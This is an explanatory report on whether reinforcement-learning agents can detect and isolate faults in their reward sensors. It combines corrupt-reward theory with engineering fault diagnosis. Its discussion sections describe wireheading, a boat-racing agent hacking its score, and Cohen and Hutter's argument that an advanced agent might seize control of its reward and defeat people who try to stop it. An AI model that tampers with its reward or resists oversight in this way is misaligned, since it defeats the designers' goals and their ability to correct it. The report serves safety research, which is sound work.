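# Can learning agents detect and isolate faults in their own reward sensors?

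## Reward sensors, their faults, and what diagnosis means

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train an agent, which may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. The agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, picks an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the result. The rule it uses to pick actions is its *policy*, and it learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward. This procedure does not check whether the reward is correct, so if the device that produces the reward breaks, the agent goes on learning from wrong numbers.

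Engineers have an established way to handle faulty sensors in aircraft and car engines. A computer compares a sensor's reading with what the rest of the system implies, raises an alarm when the two disagree, and tries to identify the faulty component. It is less clear that a learning agent could do this for its reward sensor. The agent has no other statement of its goal to check the reward against, and the fault may increase the reward it receives.

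In this report, a *reward sensor* is whatever turns events into the reward number. It can be a physical instrument, a set of tests that runs on code a language model has written, a neural network that predicts how people would rate an answer, or a person giving marks. Each of these fails in its own way. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) mentions bugs and misjudgements in evaluation programs, supervisors whom the agent deceives or improperly influences, and interference with the channel that carries the verdict.

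### True reward and observed reward

The same paper gives the standard formal description of the problem. Its starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. To this Everitt and colleagues add one ingredient. A *corrupt reward MDP*, or CRMDP, is a tuple

μ = ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩

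where S, A and R are finite sets of states, actions and rewards, with every reward between 0 and 1. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. Ṙ(s) is the *true reward*, the one the designer intends. The new ingredient is C, the corruption function, which takes a state and a true reward and returns the number that the agent receives. That number is the *observed reward*:

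R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot which discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reward. The corruption function C maps every true reward to 1 in the shower state and leaves the true reward unchanged in states where the sensor works. A conventional learner maximises the observed reward R̂, so it walks into the shower and stays there. Everitt and colleagues score an agent by its *regret*, the amount of true reward it loses compared with a policy that knew from the start which environment it was in. The robot does badly by this measure while it stays in the shower, even though its sensor always reads the maximum there.

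The agent does not know T, Ṙ or C. It knows at most a class of CRMDPs that contains its environment, and its policy can use only the history of states, actions and observed rewards. That history never includes the true reward, and an impossibility theorem in the same paper shows that if C can be any function, the agent cannot tell from the history which observed rewards to believe.

The function C does not depend on time, so a sensor that decays over months fits the model only if the state includes the sensor's age or condition. The authors also enlarge the state space to handle rewards that depend on actions. C is deterministic, so the definition excludes ordinary noise, which the authors regard as an easier problem that most reinforcement-learning methods already allow for.

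### A cleaning robot

A robot vacuum cleaner might be rewarded for the grams of dust it collects per minute. Its reward sensor counts how often particles interrupt a beam of light in the intake and converts the count into grams. The robot also has two sources of information that don't affect its reward. A scale under the dust bin measures the same quantity by the increase in weight over a minute, and a small program predicts it from the suction motor's current and the type of floor.

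On an ordinary stretch of floor, the true rate is 10 g per minute. Each of the three sources reports 10 g plus its own independent random error, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 g. A healthy counter therefore reads between 8 and 12 g in about 95 minutes out of 100.

Control engineers call a second instrument that measures the same physical quantity *hardware redundancy*, and a second estimate that comes from a model and other sensors *analytical redundancy*. The survey *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety-critical applications commonly rely on hardware redundancy. The course text *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes* (Nyberg and Frisk, 2019) gives the reasons for wanting analytical redundancy instead: extra hardware costs money, takes up space and adds weight, and some components cannot be duplicated.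 However, analytical redundancy requires someone to build a good model.

### Kinds of fault

In engineering, a fault is generally any unpermitted deviation of a system from its normal behaviour. For a reward sensor, it is more useful to define a fault more narrowly, as a persistent or systematic gap between the value the sensor outputs and the value it should output.

| Fault | Effect on the reading | In the dust counter |
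|---|---|---|
| Bias | A constant error | A scratched lens adds 4 g to every reading |
| Drift | An error that grows slowly | A film of dirt adds another 0.1 g each day |
| Stuck value | The same output whatever happens | The counter shows 10 g with the motor off |
| Intermittent error | An error that comes and goes | A loose connector gives a few minutes of zeros |
| Error confined to some states | Wrong readings in certain situations only | Sunlight in the hall trips the beam and the counter shows 25 g |
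| Error the agent causes | Wrong readings that follow from the agent's actions | The robot rocks back and forth, and grit already in the intake crosses the beam again |

The first four rows will be familiar to maintenance engineers, though usage varies. Nyberg and Frisk use "drift" for a change in either a sensor's bias or its gain (the factor by which it multiplies the true value). *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a paper on a dataset of drone flight anomalies, uses the word only for gradual deviation, and lists drift and stuck values as particularly challenging cases. A stuck counter is awkward because one frozen at 10 is still correct as long as the true rate happens to be 10 g.

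Bias is the simplest case mathematically. Chow (1976), in *Analytical Studies of the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Technique for Failure Detection*, writes a "sensor step" as the normal measurement equation plus a constant ν from an unknown time θ onward. A "sensor jump" adds ν only at time θ, so only one reading is wrong. A single jump would not count as a fault under the definition above, since it neither lasts nor repeats. An intermittent error does repeat, as in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), where a camera's measurements occasionally fail a consistency test in a storm while the radar next to it stays normal.

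The last two rows show how reward sensors differ from thermometers. The shower robot's error is confined to one state, but it is harmful because the robot decides how much time to spend there. Everitt and colleagues also describe *wireheading*, in which an intelligent agent hijacks its reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward. Classical diagnosis gives deliberate faults some attention. Sheikhi and colleagues include stealthy, adversarial manipulation in their definition of a fault. They describe modelling it as a game between the diagnostic filter and an attacker who tries to evade it, but leave that game outside the scope of their survey. Most of the methods they review assume that the fault does not respond to the monitor. A learning agent can violate that assumption without intending to deceive, because learning by reward favours whatever raises the reading.

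### What a sensor fault is not

Averaging reduces random noise but not systematic error. Over 100 minutes, the mean of the counter's random errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 g, while a bias of 4 g is still 4 g. Everitt and colleagues call reward corruption the harder problem because the observed reward may not be an unbiased estimate of the true one, and more data of the same sort will not fix that. The remedies also differ. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* advises giving less weight to the readings of a sensor that has become erratic, but treating a bias or scale error as an unknown and estimating it. Chow counts a change in the amount of noise as a sensor failure too. A dust counter whose random error has grown from 1 g to 5 g does need repair, but its average is correct. A robot that learns from it will learn slowly, but it will not learn the wrong thing.

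Nyberg and Frisk define a *disturbance* as an unknown and uncontrolled input to the system. Suppose a pillow bursts and the robot suddenly collects 30 g a minute. The counter and the scale both jump to 30, and both are right. If feathers hardly load the motor, the model's prediction may stay near 10, and a badly designed monitor would then wrongly attribute the mismatch to the counter instead of the model. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore require a diagnostic signal to stay near zero when there is no fault, whatever the disturbance.

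The distinction that matters most for reward is between a sensor fault and a *wrong target*, meaning a sensor that correctly reports a quantity the designer did not really want. Everitt and colleagues take an example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets over and over. It collected a high reward and lost every race. The score counter was in perfect order; the trouble was that score is not the same as winning. In a CRMDP this looks just like the shower, because C absorbs every difference between the designer's intention and the number received. That is reasonable if the aim is to study what an optimiser does with a misleading reward. For diagnosis it hides something. Write q for the actual value of the quantity that the sensor should measure, in the same units as the reward. Then

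R̂ − Ṙ = (R̂ − q) + (q − Ṙ)

The first bracket contains the sensor fault and any noise, and the second contains the error from having the wrong target. The robot's scale and motor model both estimate q, the grams of dust that went into the bin, so a *residual*, which is a reading minus its prediction from other information, can expose an error in the first bracket but not in the second. If the robot spends all day in the workshop, where sawdust is plentiful, the counter, the scale and the prediction can agree to within a gram while the living room stays dirty. Finding that error requires information about what the owner wanted.

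The line between a sensor fault and a wrong target is clear for a dust counter, because the counter is supposed to measure grams of dust. It is less clear for a human rater, because it depends on what the rater is supposed to report. If that is the true quality of an answer, then q is nearly the same as the designer's intention, and almost every mistake counts as a sensor fault. If it is an honest first impression, then a high rating for an answer that merely sounds right is a case of wrong target. The choice is a stipulation, but it determines what a second source would have to measure to be useful as a check.

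### Detect, isolate, estimate

Nyberg and Frisk date the first research reports on model-based diagnosis to the early 1970s and list chemical plants and aerospace among the earliest applications. Alan Willsky, an engineer at MIT, reviewed the early work in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975; published in *Automatica* in 1976). The survey covered filters designed to be sensitive to particular failures, statistical tests on a filter's prediction errors, and models in which the system switches randomly between modes. It came out of a NASA-funded project on digital flight control, which Bueno, Chow and colleagues describe in *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*. By 1984, when Willsky wrote *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems*, people were applying the same ideas to electrocardiograms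 and motorway traffic.

Chow, a student of Willsky's, divided the work into three tasks that have hardly changed since. *Detection* is deciding whether there is a fault, *isolation* is determining which component has it, and *estimation*, which some authors call identification, is finding how large it is and how it develops over time. Sheikhi and colleagues add a fourth task, mitigation, which is acting on the fault. Suppose that over an hour the dust counter averages 14 g, the scale 10.1 g and the motor prediction 9.9 g. The disagreement indicates a fault (detection). The scale and the motor prediction are independent and agree with each other, which points to the counter (isolation), and the counter's error is about 4 g (estimation). A *false alarm* occurs when a monitor reports a fault although all three sources are sound, and a *missed fault* occurs when it reports none in a case like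 this one.

A system can detect a fault without being able to isolate it. Nyberg and Frisk describe a check in production cars that compares the measured air flow into the engine with a value from a lookup table based on manifold pressure and engine speed. A large difference shows that something is wrong, but the cause could be a fault in any of the three sensors, or a leak. The diagnostic engine in *AI Space Cortex* (2025), a control system for space robots, reports its diagnoses as *ambiguity groups*, sets of components that it cannot tell apart using the available measurements. One such group for the system's robot arm contains a sensor at the tip of the arm and the model component for the arm's geometry. An agent in the same position would know that its reward sensor disagreed with its model, but not which of the two to distrust.

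Success rates for detecting and isolating sensor faults can differ widely. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) includes a side experiment on 10,707 simulated measurements from turbofan jet engines, each with a drift or step fault in one sensor. The method raised an alarm on 36.9% of them and identified the right sensor in 89.4% of those cases, so about a third of the faulty measurements were correctly diagnosed. The detection rate is low partly because the count includes drifts that had only just begun and were still tiny. Even so, isolation was the more reliable step here, and reporting only its success rate would leave out most of the failures.

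The same filter that tracks a system's state can also estimate the size of a sensor fault. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) describes a filter that tracks a spacecraft's orientation. It checks its past prediction errors for slow drifts, tests each sensor separately to find the faulty one, and then adds the gyroscope's bias to the unknowns it estimates. The spacecraft can then keep using the gyroscope by correcting its readings for the estimated bias. Alternatively, a controller can replace the faulty reading with an estimate, as Nyberg and Frisk describe. The cleaning robot could use either remedy, by subtracting 4 g from the counter's reading or by taking its reward from the scale. If it uses the scale, the scale becomes its reward sensor, and the robot's learning will respond to the scale's faults as it did to the counter's.

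## Why reward data alone cannot reveal corruption

The cleaning robot could trace a fault to its dust counter because its builders had also given it a scale and a motor model, and had decided that all three estimate grams of dust. Many learning agents receive only the reward, so the impossibility theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to them.

The theorem sets a lower limit on regret. If Ġ_t(μ, π) is the total true reward that a policy π can expect over t steps in a world μ, its regret there is

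Reg(μ, π, t) = max_π′ Ġ_t(μ, π′) − Ġ_t(μ, π)

Since the agent knows only the class 𝓜 that contains its world, the paper evaluates a policy by its *worst-case regret*, Reg(𝓜, π, t), the policy's largest regret across all worlds in 𝓜.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Suppose that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then for every policy π,

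Reg(𝓜, π, t) ≥ ½ max_π̌ Reg(𝓜, π̌, t)

In other words, even the best policy has a worst case at least half as bad as that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world μ with a mirror world μ⁻, in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function is C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). If the sensor is accurate in μ, the sensor in μ⁻ reports 1 minus the true reward. The argument then takes four steps.

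1. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, because C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(Ṙ(s)). The agent receives the same data, so any policy behaves in the same way in both.
2. At each step the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. Over t steps, a policy's totals in μ and μ⁻ therefore add up to t.
3. Let B be the highest total that any policy can reach in μ, and W the lowest. The policy that does worst in μ does best in μ⁻, where it collects t − W.
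4. Add the regrets of a policy π in the two worlds. The sum is B + (t − W) − t, or B − W, whatever π does. At least one of the two regrets must be half of that or more.

B − W is also the regret of the worst possible policy in μ. The theorem follows from applying the argument to the world where B − W is largest.

In a simple example, a robot moves freely between a hall, where it observes a reward of 0, and a kitchen, where it observes 1. If every reward is either 0 or 1, four true reward functions fit these readings.

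| True reward (hall, kitchen) | Where the sensor is wrong | Loss per step in the hall | Loss per step in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Nowhere | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | Both rooms | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Kitchen | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | Hall | 0 | 0 |

A robot that spends a fraction p of its time in the kitchen loses 1 − p per step if the sensor is accurate and p per step if the sensor inverts every reading. The larger of these losses is always at least ½. The robot can guarantee a loss of exactly ½ by dividing its time equally between the rooms, which doesn't require the sensor.

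Everitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the robot in the shower. The robot might suspect that the shower's high reward is corrupt and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one. They find the theorem unsurprising because allowing every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward.

Adding instruments alone doesn't change this. A scale reading can be part of the state, but under the theorem the true reward can be any function of the state, including one that is high when the scale shows no dust. The scale becomes useful once someone rules that function out, as the vacuum cleaner's builders did when they decided the machine should collect dust.

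### A few corrupt states in an easy environment

A class that contains every possible fault is an extreme case. Suppose the robot in the two-room example knows that its sensor is wrong in at most one room. That eliminates the second row of the table. In each remaining row, the kitchen is at least as good as the hall, so the robot can act optimally by staying in the kitchen, even though it still can't tell whether its sensor is faulty or in which room.

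With two corrupt states, the agent can no longer count on acting well either. Everitt and colleagues divide the states into *safe* ones, where the designers have made sure that the reward is correct, and *risky* ones, of which at most q are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other and stay where it likes, and where good states are common. At least half of the risky states, for instance, must have a true reward of ½ or more. This condition excludes environments where the only worthwhile state has a false observed reward of 0. They considered assuming instead that observed and true rewards differ only slightly, but the shower and the boat race both violate that.

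They then consider two idealised Bayesian agents. Each starts with a probability for every world in the class (its *prior*) and updates these probabilities as data come in. One maximises the expected observed reward. The other knows that rewards may be corrupt, treats them only as evidence, and maximises the expected true reward. Theorem 16 in the paper states that for any number n of risky states and any q with n ≥ q > 1, there is a class of worlds meeting all these conditions in which both agents have a long-run average regret of

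1 − 1/n

per step. Rewards in the construction run from 1/n to 1, so no agent could do worse.

Suppose a corruption-aware agent faces ten rooms whose observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of the rooms are corrupt. After visiting every room, the agent will usually settle in the one that shows 1.0. But it would see the same readings if that room were really worth 0.1, the room that shows 0.1 were really worth 1.0, and the other eight readings were correct. It would then lose 0.9 per step forever. Distrusting high readings does not protect the agent. If its prior leads it to settle in the room that shows 0.7, that room could also be worth 0.1 without changing any of the readings. If it chooses the room that shows 0.1, it loses 0.9 per step if every reading is correct.

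The reason lies in Bayes' rule. Two worlds that produce the same observations give the data the same probability, so the ratio between the agent's probabilities for them stays where the prior put it:

P(honest | data) / P(swapped | data) = P(honest) / P(swapped)

If the agent visited the ten rooms another thousand times, it would see the same ten numbers. Knowing that corruption is possible adds the swapped world to the agent's hypotheses, but gives it no evidence for or against that world.

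This is a worst-case result for a specially constructed class of worlds. It also requires a prior that makes the agent favour a single state, although nearly all priors do. If faults occurred as often and in the places that its prior implies, the corruption-aware agent would do as well on average as any agent could. Everitt and colleagues study the worst case because, in their examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if faults occurred at random.

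An agent can limit the damage without finding the fault. One method is *quantilisation*, in which the agent visits every state and then picks at random among those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If it can stay in any state, and a fraction f of the states is corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps the average regret below 1 − (1 − √f)², or about 0.06 when f is 0.1%. In the ten-room example, the recommended threshold is about 0.55, which leaves the five rooms with readings from 0.6 to 1.0. If the readings of the top and bottom rooms are swapped, the agent's expected true reward is 0.62 per step. That is a loss of 0.38, compared with a loss of 0.9 for the Bayesian agents. When the sensor is accurate, the quantilising agent still loses 0.2 per step.

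An agent that learns from a person's behaviour instead of a reward signal can face the same ambiguity. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, an agent infers the reward by watching a human who knows it. Everitt and colleagues describe a two-state example in which the agent, whenever it is in state 2, perceives the human trying to stay there, and half of these attempts end in state 1. The human may like state 2 and succeed in staying only half the time, or may want to leave and succeed half the time, while a fault in state 2 makes the agent misread the attempt. Both explanations predict the same data. An agent that considers faults unlikely will stay in state 2, and if the human wanted to leave, its regret is maximal.

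### The number on the box and the number sent

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a related conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* by considering what a very capable agent would infer about the source of its reward. (Hutter also co-wrote the CRMDP paper.) If people send a large reward because something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

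*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, explains this with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced so far: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number that reaches the camera. Cohen calls these the *distal* and *proximal* models in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

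The agent can tell the two models apart by experiment. If it holds a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, it receives the number on the paper as its reward. This refutes the distal model, at least for an agent that takes whatever it receives to be its reward. To the designer, the same result is plainly a sensor fault, because the camera reported something other than the number on the box.

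A more careful agent could keep a third hypothesis, that the box still gives the true reward and the paper caused a false reading. Everitt and colleagues' corruption-aware agent would reason this way. But the third hypothesis and the proximal model predict the same number in the experiment, so the result doesn't favour either. The agent needs to know beforehand that the box gives the true reward.

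The argument rests on six assumptions, four of which lead to the experiment: the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would; it plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information; it does not start out heavily biased towards the distal model; and testing the models takes few resources. The other two concern whether the agent could then seize control of the reward and defeat people who tried to stop it. They belong to the question of incentives, which *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had already reviewed.

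Cohen accepts that these assumptions can fail. For a chess program, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that simulates chess, and moving pawns is a poor way to test which is true. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may not find any experiment worthwhile. Cohen has also deliberately designed an agent that does not value information in the usual way. It judges each plan by its worst outcome under the hypotheses that still fit its past, so it avoids unfamiliar experiments. The assumptions are more plausible for an agent that plans far ahead and already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its work.

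One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards were wrong. Cohen replied that the message has to arrive somehow, perhaps through a button. The proximal model then becomes "the reward is the number the camera receives while nobody is pressing the button", which also fits the new data. This model is a little more complicated, and Cohen allows that enough such complications might lead an agent to dismiss it. The approach could therefore help with fault diagnosis, but it would rely on the agent's preference for simple explanations, not on evidence that contradicts the proximal model.

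A more basic objection is that trained agents may not think about reward at all. Alex Turner argues in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward changes a network during training without necessarily becoming what the network seeks. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the environment.

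Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must work out in the first few rounds of each game what scores points, so it must treat the score as evidence about its goal. This argument is convincing for agents that have to learn new goals while they work, but less so for a policy that has finished training and no longer receives reward. Turner's objection therefore weakens the prediction that agents will interfere with their rewards. It doesn't help agents diagnose a faulty sensor, because a policy with no hypothesis about where its reward comes from cannot detect a fault in the source, and training continues to reinforce whatever the faulty sensor scores highly.

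### Knowledge that restores learnability

The No Free Lunch theorem assumes that the agent knows nothing about the corruption, whereas real designers know a good deal. Everitt and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to state how observed and true rewards are related. In Theorem 16, however, the agent knows the maximum number of corrupt states and still fails. Knowledge about the corruption helps only when it excludes the particular worlds that the data cannot separate.

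Safe states, for example, are not enough if the agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state. The agent cannot use a reliable reading in the laboratory to check the reward in the shower. It also needs *decoupled feedback*, which is information about the reward of states other than the one it is in, such as when a supervisor in the laboratory tells the agent how good the shower is. It also helps to assume that the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, because an isolated peak is then suspicious.

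A designer may also know that the observed reward is roughly right in ordinary use. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a condition from Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) that the observed reward must correlate with the true reward under a *reference policy*, some existing way of behaving. They call the observed reward hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. In the two-room example, suppose the reference policy visits both rooms. Then only the honest sensor has a positive correlation. The inverting sensor has a correlation of −1, and in the other two rows the true reward does not vary, so nothing can correlate with it. The condition is weaker in a larger world. If the reference policy rarely enters the shower, the reading there can be completely wrong with little effect on the correlation.

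Many true reward functions may satisfy such a condition, but the agent does not have to choose between them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) presents a method that trains a policy against every observed reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. Like quantilisation, this method is meant to produce acceptable behaviour even when the agent has not located the fault.

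When faults come and go, a limit on the total corruption can be enough to bound the error in reward estimates. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) gives such bounds for the estimated reward of an action in a state. If the total corruption over T episodes is at most C, and the agent has tried the action N times, corruption adds at most C/N + C/T to the usual statistical error. With C = 20, N = 1,000 and T = 10,000, that is 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bounds still hold if the designer overestimates C. But they only limit the estimate's distance from the average reward over all episodes. A permanently scratched lens shifts that average too, so the bounds don't limit the error it causes.

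Designers can also restrict what the agent is able to do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues (2022) about *unhackable* pairs of reward functions, in which no change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. If the available policies include all small variations on some policy, two unhackable rewards must rank every policy identically, unless one of them is trivial and gives all policies the same value. If the set of policies is finite, then under a mild condition the true reward always has a useful but imperfect substitute that is unhackable, but someone who does not know the true reward cannot tell which substitutes are unhackable.

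Another approach is to restrict what can count as a true reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers states that have different rewards but no observable difference between them, so no experiment could show the agent which reward it had earned. The paper proposes defining rewards only over states that differ in their observable consequences. This rules out goals that leave no trace in the agent's experience, but it does not rule out the mirror world, because the robot can already tell the hall from the kitchen and still has no reason to think that one is better.

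## Comparing the reward with a prediction: residuals and observers

Unlike an agent that has only its rewards, the cleaning robot can use its builders' knowledge of how dust, weight and motor current are related. *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) divides diagnosis into two stages: a program uses such knowledge to generate residuals, then decides from them whether something has failed. The decision depends on a threshold, but no threshold will help if the residuals no longer show the fault.

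### Parity relations

A *parity relation* is a combination of readings that equals zero in a healthy system, whatever the system is doing. Nyberg (1997), in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, credits the idea to Potter and Suman, who in 1977 applied it to readings taken at the same moment. Chow and Willsky extended it to readings taken at different times. Their extension matters because most instruments on a machine don't duplicate each other.

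Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, give the example of a system with a velocity sensor, y₁, and an acceleration sensor, y₂. If the readings are T seconds apart and the acceleration hardly changes in between, then

r(k) = y₁(k) − y₁(k−1) − T y₂(k−1)

should be zero. In other words, the old velocity and the acceleration together predict the new velocity. Lou and colleagues call such a prediction a "synthetic measurement", which one can compare directly with the real one.

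The robot's scale allows a similar comparison. If m(k) is the weight of the dust bin at the end of minute k, and R̂(k) is the counter's reading for that minute, the residual is

r(k) = R̂(k) − [m(k) − m(k−1)]

A bias of 4 g in the counter makes this residual about 4 g every minute. A fault in the scale can look different. If the scale's zero point suddenly shifts up by 50 g, the residual is −50 g in that minute and then returns to zero, because from then on both weights include the extra 50 g and it cancels out.

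Nyberg calls a fault *strongly detectable* if some residual stays away from zero for as long as a constant fault lasts. Otherwise a detectable fault is only weakly detectable, like the shift in the scale. Whether a fault is strongly detectable depends on the system and its sensors, not on the particular filter. One of Nyberg's examples is an inverted pendulum with three sensors. Constant faults in two of them are strongly detectable, but a constant fault in the third, which measures the position of the pendulum's base, is not. The equations of motion are the same wherever the base stands, so a constant error in its measured position looks just like a real displacement. Chen and Patton showed in 1994 that one type of filter could not strongly detect this fault, but left open whether another type could. Nyberg's theorem shows that no linear residual generator of the kind engineers normally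 use can do so.

There is a general recipe for finding parity relations. Suppose a linear model describes the system:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),  y(k) = C x(k)

Here x is the hidden state, u the known inputs and y the list of sensor readings. The recipe has four steps:

1. Collect the readings from p + 1 consecutive moments in one long list, and subtract the effect of the known inputs.
2. Stack the matrices C, CA, CA², …, CAᵖ into one tall matrix O. In a healthy, noise-free system, the list equals O times the state at the first of those moments.
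3. Find a row of weights w, not all zero, for which wO = 0.
4. Multiply the list by w. The unknown state drops out, so the result is zero whatever the state was.

A faulty sensor adds its errors to the list, and the residual becomes w times those errors.

The recipe assumes that the model is correct. Lou and colleagues point out that model errors are a bigger problem for fault detection than for control. A controller is designed to keep error signals small, whereas a fault detector amplifies them, including any modelling error that resembles a fault. Suppose the robot's motor model predicts anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 times the actual amount of dust, depending on the carpet. Even without noise, a healthy counter's residual could then range from −2 to 2 g at a true rate of 10 g, and from −6 to 6 g when a burst pillow raises the rate to 30 g.

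The comparison with the scale avoids this problem because it relies on conservation of mass, which holds on any carpet. The relation between velocity and acceleration also holds when there is drag. Lou and colleagues therefore recommend using only the most reliable relations. Their paper gives a procedure that uses a single matrix decomposition to rank all the parity relations of a system by their robustness to model errors.

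Many reward sensors have no relation as reliable as the conservation of mass to predict their readings. For example, no such law connects a human rater's marks with the text of an answer, so a designer who wants to predict the marks has to learn the relation from examples. The most plentiful examples are earlier marks from the same rater.

### Observers and innovations

A parity relation uses readings from a short window of time. An *observer* instead keeps a running estimate x̂ of the hidden state and corrects it with each new set of readings. The standard form is the Luenberger observer:

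x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L [y(k) − C x̂(k)]

The bracket contains the residuals. The matrix L, called the *gain*, determines how far each residual moves the estimate. If e = x − x̂ is the error in the estimate, subtracting this equation from the model gives

e(k+1) = (A − LC) e(k)

Engineers choose L so that the error shrinks towards zero. This lets the observer start from a wrong guess and still find the state.

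A Kalman filter works the same way, but calculates its gain from how noisy the readings are and how much the state changes unpredictably. Its residual is called the *innovation* because it is the part of a reading that earlier readings did not predict. If the model and noise levels are right, the innovations average zero and are uncorrelated with each other, so a long run of innovations with the same sign suggests that something is wrong.

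An engineer can treat the reward as one more sensor reading, which adds a row to the output equation:

R̂(k) = c x(k) + n(k) + f(k)

The designer has to supply c, a row of weights that describes how the measured quantity depends on the state. The term n is random noise, and f is the fault.

Let ℓ be the column of L that multiplies the reward's residual. Leaving out the noise, a fault has two effects:

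r(k) = c e(k) + f(k)

e(k+1) = (A − LC) e(k) − ℓ f(k)

The fault enters the residual directly, but through ℓ it also moves the state estimate towards the false reading. This brings the prediction closer to the faulty sensor's output, so the residual shrinks.

### How an estimate absorbs a bias

In the simplest case, the observer tracks a constant quantity using only the suspect sensor. The equation reduces to

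x̂(k+1) = x̂(k) + h [R̂(k) − x̂(k)]

where h is the gain. Suppose that h is 0.5, that the dust rate is 10 g per minute and that the estimate is also 10. A scratch on the lens then adds 4 g to every reading. The first faulty reading is 14, which gives a residual of 4 and moves the estimate to 12. The next residual is 2 and the estimate moves to 13, and so on. In general, a bias f produces the residuals

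f, f/2, f/4, f/8, …

By the tenth faulty reading, the residual is below 0.01 g and the estimate is almost exactly 14. The fault is still there, but the observer's estimate now includes the error it causes. With the counter's usual noise, the residuals of a healthy robot have a standard deviation of about 1.15 g, so by the third minute the fault's effect on the residual is already smaller than the noise.

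A lower gain only delays this. With a gain of 0.1, the residual takes about seven minutes to halve, but the estimate follows a real change in the dust just as slowly. If the robot rolls onto a dirtier carpet and the true rate rises from 10 to 14 g, the readings and residuals are also the same as those from the scratched lens.

Gradual faults are harder still to detect. If a film of dirt adds 0.1 g per day and the observer updates every minute, the residual settles at the growth per update divided by the gain, or about 0.00014 g. It stays there even after the total error has reached several grams.

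### Reward models and temporal-difference errors

A learning agent can predict the reward itself by training a *reward model*, a function that estimates the reward from the state and the action. But if the agent trains the model on observed rewards, the model absorbs the fault in the same way. Training to minimise the squared error pulls each prediction towards the average of the rewards observed in that situation, including the false ones. Suppose that the model has averaged 100 correct readings of 10 g when the 4 g bias appears. After 100 faulty readings it predicts 12 g, so the residual has halved to 2 g. After 900 it predicts 13.6 g, and the residual is 0.4 g. If the lens was scratched from the start, the average residual stays at zero.

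A fault confined to one place harms learning more than a constant bias, because it changes which places look best. Suppose that sunlight in the hall makes the counter show 25 g instead of 10 g, and that the robot keeps a separate prediction for each room, again with a gain of 0.5. The residuals in the hall are 15, 7.5, 3.75 and so on. After four sunny minutes, the model predicts 24 g for that room. If someone then shades the counter so that it correctly shows 10 g, the residual jumps to −14. A monitor that relied on this model would have missed most of the fault, then raised an alarm when the counter was fixed.

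The designer could train the model while the sensor is known to be sound and then stop updating the model. The residual in the sunny hall would stay at 15 g. However, this requires a period when the rewards were correct, and the frozen model's predictions become less accurate as the carpets wear or the robot visits rooms missing from the training data.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already calculate a quantity that looks like a residual. They estimate the *value* V(s) of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ for some discount factor γ below 1. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives the reward R̂, the *temporal-difference error* is

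δ = R̂ + γV(s′) − V(s)

The temporal-difference error δ is a new estimate, based on the latest reward, minus the old estimate V(s). The algorithm then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).

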